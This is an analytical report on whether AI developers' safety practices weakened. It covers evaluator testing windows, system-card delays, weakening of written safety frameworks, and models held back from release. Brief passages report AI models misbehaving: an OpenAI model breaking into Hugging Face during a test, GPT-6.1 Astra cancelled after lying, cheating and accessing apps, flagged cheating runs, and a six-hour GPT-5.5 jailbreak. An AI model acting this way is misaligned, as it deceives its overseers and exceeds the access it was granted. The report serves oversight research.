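In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave evaluators only days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats this and includes a current tester's complaint that the company should be getting more cautious, not less. Fifteen months later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from some testers of a smaller drop, from weeks to days.

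The evidence supports the second half of the Financial Times claim. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week that February and to o1-preview for about a week the previous September. The comparison with GPT-4 is much weaker, because the six months for GPT-4 roughly cover a whole testing programme, while the seven days for GPT-4.5 cover one organisation's access to one version. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. The experts probed the model and gave feedback in between, but miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had access.

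A fairer comparison for GPT-4 would be the whole testing programme for a later model, such as GPT-4o. Outside testers worked with versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release, until late June. That is much shorter than GPT-4's seven months, but still a matter of months. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI names five outside organisations that ran tests (SecureBio, CAISI, the UK institute, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular) but gives dates for only one. The total amount of testing could rise while the typical window shrinks, because five evaluators with a week each do more testing in total than one evaluator with three weeks.

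METR's own evaluations are the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, since they involve one evaluator and mostly one developer. METR's testing time grew from 5 weekdays for o1-preview to 17 for GPT-5, then fell to 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The trend therefore depends on the starting point, because testing time rose by 80% from o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but fell by almost half from GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited greater access and better methods with making the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

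The later drop may be harmless, since METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and a small upgrade needs less testing. It would be more worrying if the next much more capable model also got nine weekdays.

The evidence of a fall is somewhat stronger at Anthropic, though it comes from very few tests. The UK institute had six weekdays to test Claude Opus 4.5 and only three for Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later. But CAISI, in the US, had one week for each model, so whether testing time appears to have fallen depends on which evaluator's figures are used. The figures also don't show whether Anthropic set these limits. The evaluators may have set them, since a government institute has limited staff and other models to test.

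Since late 2024, outside evaluators have often had about a week to test models, even very capable ones, and the longer testing periods of mid-2025 did not become the norm. The record does not support a steady fall from months to days. The testers quoted by Axios may be right that things got worse by mid-2026, but outsiders can't check without dates for that year's later models.

### Twenty business days

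The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides a benchmark for testing time. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, is narrower. As quoted by miclchen, it describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

None of the completed tests in the table lasted the benchmark 20 working days. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark. METR came closest with GPT-5, taking 17 weekdays to produce preliminary results. There were 20 weekdays between METR's first access and the day before release, but it is unclear whether METR still had access in the final week.

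A shorter test isn't necessarily a failure. Six of the models with known windows were released before the code or within about a month of it, and "most" allows exceptions. A minor update to a well-tested model probably doesn't need four weeks. The benchmark is most useful for large gains in ability, which is also where AEF-1 applies it. An indicator could therefore track the share of the 20 days that each major new model gets, and treat minor updates separately.

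A longer window also has a drawback. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal over 20 business days, so an evaluator that starts early may test something quite different from what the developer releases. SecureBio had a mild form of this problem in only eight days, when it tested two versions of GPT-5.5 that both differed slightly from the one OpenAI deployed. It planned to repeat its tests on the released model. This is another reason to record the date of the final version.

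### What extra time is good for

With three weeks or less, evaluators can try standard prompts, run existing benchmarks and find the obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unusual model, build the software that lets a model work at its best, or repeat failed tests in that time. Longer access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, or to overstate one because of a few lucky runs. Charnock and colleagues base this argument on how evaluators work and don't measure how many more problems a fourth week uncovers, though such a measurement would be valuable.

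Evaluators' own accounts of their tests fit the argument. After a week of testing o1-preview, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It tested o3 with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

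Apollo Research gave the clearest sign that a testing window was too short. It received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. A table of testing windows would list Apollo's several days of access but omit that it reached no conclusion.

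The checks that take longest can also change a model's test results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half of the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes. When METR's staff read failed attempts by an earlier version, they found seven faulty tasks, and leaving those out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The correction didn't affect METR's conclusion that the risk was low, but one of that size could matter for a model close to a capability threshold.

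Some serious problems turn up quickly. A jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours to find. More time would have been useful afterwards to test OpenAI's fixes.

### More tests per day

OpenAI responded to the complaint about speed by saying that it uses automated tools and tests near-final models, according to City AM. This is a reasonable answer for tests that evaluators repeat on every model, but it doesn't help much when an evaluator needs to invent a new experiment, as Apollo did.

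METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests how much staff time automation can save. Software scanned 385 test runs and flagged 27 in which the model might have cheated. METR's staff read those 27 and confirmed 14. They didn't have to read the other 358, but they still had to judge each flagged run, because nearly half of the flags were wrong. In an earlier check, the same software had caught 95% of known cases of cheating.

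The number of days is also a poor measure of how many tests an evaluator can run. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, according to Axios. Test results also depend on the computing budget. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for each simulated network. OpenAI reports that scores were still rising at those limits, so a larger budget would probably have revealed more ability in the same number of days.

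Evaluators could avoid these problems by reporting the share of planned tests that they finish before release. They would write a dated list of tests before they get the model, then count how many they completed. They should also report a second share that counts only tests run on the released version.

| | Spring model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | 15 days | 8 days |
| Tests planned | 40 | 60 |
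| Tests finished before release | 24 | 54 |
| Share finished | 60% | 90% |
| Tests finished on the released version | 20 | 15 |
| Share finished on the released version | 50% | 25% |

Taken alone, the shorter window in the autumn would suggest that testing had got much worse, while the share of tests finished before release would support the developer's defence that faster tools made up for the lost days. The last row shows a real problem, because most of the autumn tests examined a model that the developer then changed. Whether this matters depends on how large the changes were, so the developer should describe them.

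Evaluators need to set the test plan before they learn how long they will have. Otherwise, an evaluator who expects three days will plan three days of tests and finish them all. Evaluators should also mark the tests that matter most for the release decision, since finishing 54 easy tests and skipping 6 hard ones would still give a 90% completion rate. Apollo's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would count as unfinished under this measure, although it would add several days to a measure of total testing time.

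Reports of unfinished tests should state the reason, because it may not be a lack of time. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges (85%) in CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications, because of technical trouble with the setup. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was rushing. It also skipped a set of hacking puzzles for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of GPT-5.5 that uses more computing power, because the ordinary version had already mastered them.

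A weakness of both this measure and the testing window is that outsiders learn the figures late. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 on April 9, 2026, and OpenAI dated the system card April 23, so for two weeks outsiders didn't know how long the window had been. If evaluators published their dates and completion rates as soon as they stopped testing, the figures could serve as a warning about that model and not just the next one. Because testing is voluntary and evaluators depend on developers' goodwill, they would need the developer to agree to this before they start.

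Outside testing may also be shifting to earlier than the days just before a release. Some evaluators want to test models during training, according to Axios, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before it is released. METR lists two broader risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. A company that took part in a two-month review and then gave evaluators only three days before each release might be raising its standard. A data series that covers only the days before release would show a decline, so it should list such reviews in separate rows.

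### How long after release the system card appears

Outsiders usually learn about a developer's tests from the system card, so a late card delays every indicator that depends on it. The lag is easy to measure by counting the days from when customers could first use the model to the date of the card.

Three well-known releases in the spring and summer of 2025 did badly on this measure. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its model card 22 days later, on April 16. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a model card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August, about six weeks late.

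An average lag would hide the worst of these cases. Google's 22 days and xAI's six weeks average about a month, but that figure excludes GPT-4.1 because OpenAI never published a card for it. A developer could lower its average by not publishing its slowest cards. A better measure is the share of models that had a card on the day of release, along with the share that had one 30 days later. The series also has to include every major release, because these three became well known for their late or missing cards and can't show what was normal in 2025.

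On this measure, OpenAI's standard was clearly higher for its more recent flagship models than for GPT-4.1. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, the day a small group of partners got the model and weeks before the company planned to release it to everyone else. It published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of that model's release.

A system card published on time may still be incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes on three later dates in September. On September 9, the company explained more fully how some alignment tests related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On September 22, it corrected scores on a health test it had set up incorrectly, and on September 29 it added an appendix on a new product. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike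 Hardy, complained that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

Correcting mistakes is better than leaving them in place, so a long list of changes is not a bad sign in itself. But a reader who had to judge Astra on September 3 lacked information that OpenAI published six days later. The series could record the dates of the first card and of the last important correction to the original tests, excluding additions about other products.

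Parts of the safety evidence can also arrive late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, but published its report on the model's sabotage risk on February 10. Using only the system card's date would give a lag of zero and leave out this five-day delay. A card may also omit a version of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro version. In the GPT-5.5 card, by contrast, OpenAI explained that it generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as a good guide to the Pro version and tested Pro separately where it expected the risks to differ.

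The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. This drop suggests that the late cards of 2025 were part of a broader decline in openness.

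Part of the drop may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Adding secretive companies lowers the average even if no company becomes more secretive. Comparing only the companies and questions that appear in both editions would correct for these changes. Even then, the index would measure what developers disclose about their models, and a company can disclose less while testing just as much.

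## Measuring changes in written release rules

Safety frameworks are easier to track than testing windows because developers publish them and date most versions. Comparing versions is harder because one revision can alter dozens of promises, and the developer may mention only some of them in its summary. In the first systematic count, three quarters of the changes to existing promises weakened, removed or moved them. This is evidence that written standards fell, though not necessarily the standards developers apply in practice.

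### From two documents to a list of changes

Anyone tracking a framework should save each version as soon as it appears, because developers sometimes replace the file without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed typos or links, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, which then no longer covered models that match the existing frontier without exceeding it. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a companion document, so outsiders can read the document's list of changes but can't check it.

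The researcher next splits each version into commitments. A commitment is any sentence in which the developer binds itself to a practice, from "we must" down to "we may". For each old commitment, the researcher looks for one on the same subject in the new version, even if the wording or position has changed, and codes the old one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved. Commitments that appear only in the new version count as added.

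Many of these decisions depend on small words. Replacing "we will" with "we aim to" weakens a commitment. Under Zhu's rules, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" also weakens it, because the list defines what the promise covers. Dropping an item that follows "for example" doesn't count, because the promise is the same without it.

Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research is a good test of the method. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches it only if it "has been used" this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The two passages match because they have the same subject. Zhu coded the commitment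 as weakened because version 3.0 dropped the 2x figure.

Suppose AI progress reached 2.2 times its 2020–2024 pace (an invented number). Under the old wording, an outsider could argue that a model responsible for this had crossed the threshold. The new wording would let Google DeepMind reply that 2.2 times isn't substantial, or compare the pace with a more recent, faster period.

Removing the "2x" took away the only guide to what "substantially" meant, though under Zhu's rule about examples the removal arguably shouldn't count, since the "2x" was only an example. Dropping the word "can" may matter more. A model that was able to speed up research could have met the old threshold before anyone used it that way. Now the speed-up has to happen first, which makes the threshold a poorer early warning.

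Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats. Readers of the announcement alone would learn that the thresholds had changed, but not that one of them had become vaguer.

### Three quarters of the traced changes loosened a rule

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers have published at least two versions. Zhu traced twelve revisions and coded 710 commitments. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved them, and the rest strengthened them. The revisions also added 173 new commitments.

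The last three columns of the table show how many changes each developer announced in its own account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
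| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| xAI, February 20, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account | No account | No account |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account | No account | No account |
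| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account | No account | No account |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account | No account |

The 75% figure doesn't depend on any one developer. Leaving out each in turn gives a share of between 67% and 78%. Zhu coded a commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another as weakened, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70%.

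The figure depends much more on how new commitments are counted. If every addition counted as a tightening, the share of changes that loosened a rule would fall from 75% to about 48%. That would be too generous, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for dropping a promise to stop. But ignoring additions would hide real improvements, so anyone publishing this indicator should give both figures.

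Some revisions tightened the rules. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened and introduced a new kind of capability level to track. Meta and xAI each made one revision that tightened the rules on balance.

The five developers that have published only one version don't appear in the table. Their absence shouldn't count in their favor. Amazon's and NVIDIA's frameworks, for example, date from February 2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

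### How many changes the developers announced

Zhu compared each change with the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment, or a clearly identified group containing it, had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment or group but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent otherwise.

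The silent revision rate has two forms:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 had 32 material changes, 13 of them silent and 11 partly announced. Its strict rate is (13 + 11) ÷ 32 = 75%, and its lenient rate is 13 ÷ 32 = 41%. The loss of the "2x" was partly announced, so it counts only toward the strict rate.

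Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. Of their 392 material changes, 64% were silent under the strict definition and 30% under the lenient one. About a third were silent only under the strict definition, because the developer identified roughly the right part of the framework but did not explain how it had changed.

Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient definition, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mention loosened rules about as often as tightened ones, but are less likely to make the direction of the change clear when a rule is loosened. Zhu doesn't infer a motive, since the employees who write changelogs may be more eager to describe new measures than old ones.

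Longer accounts weren't much more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long, but its strict rate was 67%. Accounts with more separate items tended to score higher, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most complete account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

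xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no silent revision rate. A ranking by this rate would omit the developer that explained least. In its June 2026 revision, xAI replaced a numerical limit, which required a model to be dishonest less than half of the time on a test called MASK, with a general description of acceptable risk.

### What replaced Anthropic's pause commitment

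In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. It softened this commitment in October 2024. If a model needed the stricter safeguards called ASL-3 and Anthropic couldn't implement them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, where the company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone who compared the two versions of the policy would have had a warning 16 months before the later change that caused a public argument.

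Version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop until that security was in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. It commits the company to delay in only two situations:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
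- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their safeguards.

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Version 3.0 has no comparable commitment to delay for models below that level.

Some promises in version 3.0 don't depend on competitors. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. It will also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers such as states became a recommendation for the whole industry.

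Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to determine whether they were dangerous. It also argued that governments had moved slowly and that no company could achieve the highest level of security alone.

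Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, object that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking that public promise would have been embarrassing, whereas publishing a report that admits to high risk and releasing the model anyway would attract less attention. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They point out that Anthropic still largely grades its own work, and that it could, for example, have committed to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

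Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the competition they now cite. He argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. A footnote in earlier versions of the policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic had earlier promised to delay "if needed", which would be a strange way to say it would delay only if others did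 too.

Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began, partly because Anthropic kept its existing protections and partly because they doubted it would ever have paused. They also note that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. The change might be reasonable for these reasons, but it still lowered the written standard for future models. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors had weaker ones, but now it starts from a lower level and promises to go further only under certain conditions.

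Anthropic has since made four smaller revisions, listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4. One let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Another narrowed the group entitled to see the fully unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version.

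The Roadmap also needs tracking, because a goal may be missing from a new version because the company met it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company removed a goal for finding ways around its own safeguards, after completing it almost three months early. A simple comparison of the two versions would count the removal as a lost commitment.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision and 2026 rewrite

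OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a beta version from December 2023. Zhu identified 32 material changes to existing commitments, 30 of which weakened them. OpenAI listed twelve changes at the end of the document, including a controversial one that allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

Two other changes do not appear in the list. In the beta, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing, but the new version leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, smaller or adapted versions of a model below the "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead highlights a new kind of report on how the company designs and checks its safeguards. This fits the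 broader pattern in Zhu's data.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded that most of the text, which dates from 2023, no longer suited its models. GPT-6 Astra seemed close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had underestimated that model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it.

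OpenAI tightened its practice before publishing any rewritten rules. It made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs, although the system adds about 20% to the computing cost, and it paused some training for about two weeks. A tracker should therefore record the rewrite from the day OpenAI announced it, but not mark it as stricter or looser until there is a finished text to compare with the old one.

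The search for moved commitments should include two other OpenAI documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) is a companion framework published in May to explain how the company's practices meet new legal requirements. It says that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a promise that appears in both may not cover the same models. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release.

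### Rules that change when they are about to apply

A developer has the strongest motive to loosen a rule just before the rule would delay a model, but the timing of a revision is weak evidence of that motive on its own. If a developer releases a major model every 60 days, half of all days fall within the 30 days before a release, so about half of its revisions would too, even if it chose their dates at random.

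A better method is to flag a change when it loosens a rule, it takes effect within 30 days of a release or a decision about safeguards, and the old wording would have required something of that model that the new wording doesn't. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but the third condition removes most coincidences. The next step is to check whether the company relied on new evidence for the flagged change.

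Anthropic's revision of May 14, 2025 meets all three conditions. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only one kind of insider threat, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in the same month, within 17 days of the revision. Under the old wording, the company would have had to protect its models against a wider group of its own employees.

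Anthropic disclosed the change, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "minor revision" of a footnote. The company argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible but not based on any new finding. In October 2024, Anthropic had already reconsidered which attackers the standard should cover. Preparing to apply a rule can reveal flaws missed when it was written, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic acted under pressure. But because of the timing, an outside reviewer should have examined the change before the safeguards took effect.

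A less discussed change came in February 2026. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to write a detailed case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold and dropped the requirement to write the case.

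Anthropic judged that the old rule did not apply to Opus 4.6, so this case doesn't strictly meet the third condition. But the rule would probably have applied to a model soon afterwards, which suggests the flag should also cover rules a developer says it is close to triggering. In Anthropic's defence, it published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway, and Risk Reports may contain much of the same analysis.

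Anthropic has revised the replacement threshold twice since, in April and July 2026. It now requires a dramatic acceleration in overall AI progress. Suppose progress would run at half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual speed. AI would be doubling the pace of research, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect runaway progress. Still, this threshold and Google DeepMind's both became harder to cross as models got better at research, so reviewers should give such thresholds particular attention.

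OpenAI's latest rewrite of its framework doesn't seem to have exempted Astra from the old rule. OpenAI announced the rewrite 16 days before it released Astra, close enough to deserve a check, but it still used the existing framework when it classified the model as "Critical" on September 1.

The 2025 revision is harder to judge. OpenAI published it on April 15, the same month it released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision followed reports of shorter safety reviews. The weakened promise of outside access had no obvious effect on o3 or o4-mini, since METR tested both before release. Each of the other 29 weakenings would need the same check.

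### How far to trust the counts

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models did all the independent checks. The checks agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction, but less well on whether developers had announced them. On that question, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

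The lenient silent rate is the least certain of the main results. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments lowers the strict rate to 49%. The finding that most traced changes loosened a rule is more reliable, although human coders should still check it.

A comparison with other industries is also missing, so nobody can tell whether a strict rate of 64% is unusual. Banks may revise their lending policies just as quietly, and hospitals may do the same with their treatment protocols. Researchers can already compare the same developer's revisions over time, though.

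The wording of release rules can change for reasons unrelated to practice. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore change "will" to "may" even if the company didn't plan to act differently. Practice can also become stricter after the wording becomes looser. Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

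Counting the commitments that were weakened or strengthened gives each one the same weight. Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Each counts as one weakened commitment, but Meta's change could determine whether the public gets a dangerous model. By the count, Meta's revision looks stricter overall, because it strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57.

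Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting separately on the rules that require a developer to stop, delay or restrict a model. They should choose these rules before the next revision appears, so that they can't pick rules to fit a conclusion they have already reached.

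## Counting the models that developers hold back

Written release rules matter only if a developer sometimes acts on them and holds a model back. The hold rate is the number of holds divided by the number of models that reached a release decision. It is the closest AI counterpart to the share of mortgage applications that lenders refuse. Developers announced several holds in the second half of 2026, which is some evidence of tightening. But nobody outside the companies can calculate a reliable rate, because developers can drop a model without telling anyone.

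### What lenders report and AI developers don't

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues measured mortgage standards mainly by the denial rate because errors and fraud distort it less than they distort borrowers' reported incomes. The denial rate also reflects exceptions that don't appear in a bank's written criteria. A bank may keep its rule that payments can't exceed a third of a borrower's income, but grant so many exceptions that the rule hardly matters. Those exceptions lower the denial rate. An AI developer can likewise leave its safety framework unchanged but interpret the thresholds more generously, and it will then hold back fewer models.

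Unlike US mortgage lenders, which must report the applications they reject, AI developers generally don't have to report the models they drop. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was one of the four models known to have reached a decision, so the cancellation rate was 25%. If it had quietly dropped two more (an invented number), the true rate would be three out of six, or 50%. Leaving out a hidden cancellation makes the rate look too low because it belongs in both the numerator and the denominator.

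Some holds stay hidden for a while. On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, "pushing back some model launches". Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing. The passage, which Johnson quotes, doesn't name the models or give their number, so the count of holds is uncertain.

Developers may also become more willing to announce their holds. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and other news may have moved the price. But if executives come to expect investors to reward caution, they will publicise holds they would once have kept quiet, and the known hold rate will rise even if developers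 hold back no more models than before.

Developers train many versions that they never intend to sell, so researchers also need a rule for when a model has reached a release decision. One workable rule is to count a model once the developer has set a launch month or started its final tests. GPT-6.1 Astra counts because OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

### The known holds of 2026

The table lists holds that developers chose themselves. The hold rate should exclude those that stopped only training or internal use, because the models had not reached a release decision. These holds should still have a separate record, since unreleased models can also do harm.

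| Decision | Kind of hold | What it affected | Counts in the hold rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, April | Restricted access | Release | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training for about two weeks, August | Delay | Training | No |
| OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first, September | Restricted access | Release of some abilities | Yes, as a partial hold |
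| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Cancellation | Release | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models, disclosed in November | Delay | Release | Yes, but the number of models is unknown |
| Anthropic limits its staff's use of a frontier model, disclosed in November | Restricted access | Internal use | No |
| Anthropic moves the training of its next model from November to January | Delay | Training | No |

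Safeguards added before a release should be listed separately from holds. In April 2026, OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 after the UK AI Security Institute found a way past them, and then released the model. Most major releases probably involve some fix of this kind, so counting fixes as holds would push every developer's rate towards 100%. A launch postponed for a fix counts as a delay.

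The table also leaves out the US order that suspended Claude Fable 5. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. Anthropic had already decided to release Fable 5, so counting the order as a hold would wrongly credit the company with caution.

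Some restrictions are harder to attribute. OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that same June, which could have been the company's own choice, a response to government pressure, or both. Such cases should go in a mixed category unless the reason is clear. Government orders are also worth recording, because a developer that has had one model suspended may hold back the next to avoid another suspension.

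A list compiled from headlines would contain mistakes. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of making a model, by six weeks. Johnson's article opens by describing this as a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, and so does the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) correctly reports the delay and adds that the company's current models remain available. The pause on general releases is a separate decision about models that already exist.

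### How much tightening the holds show

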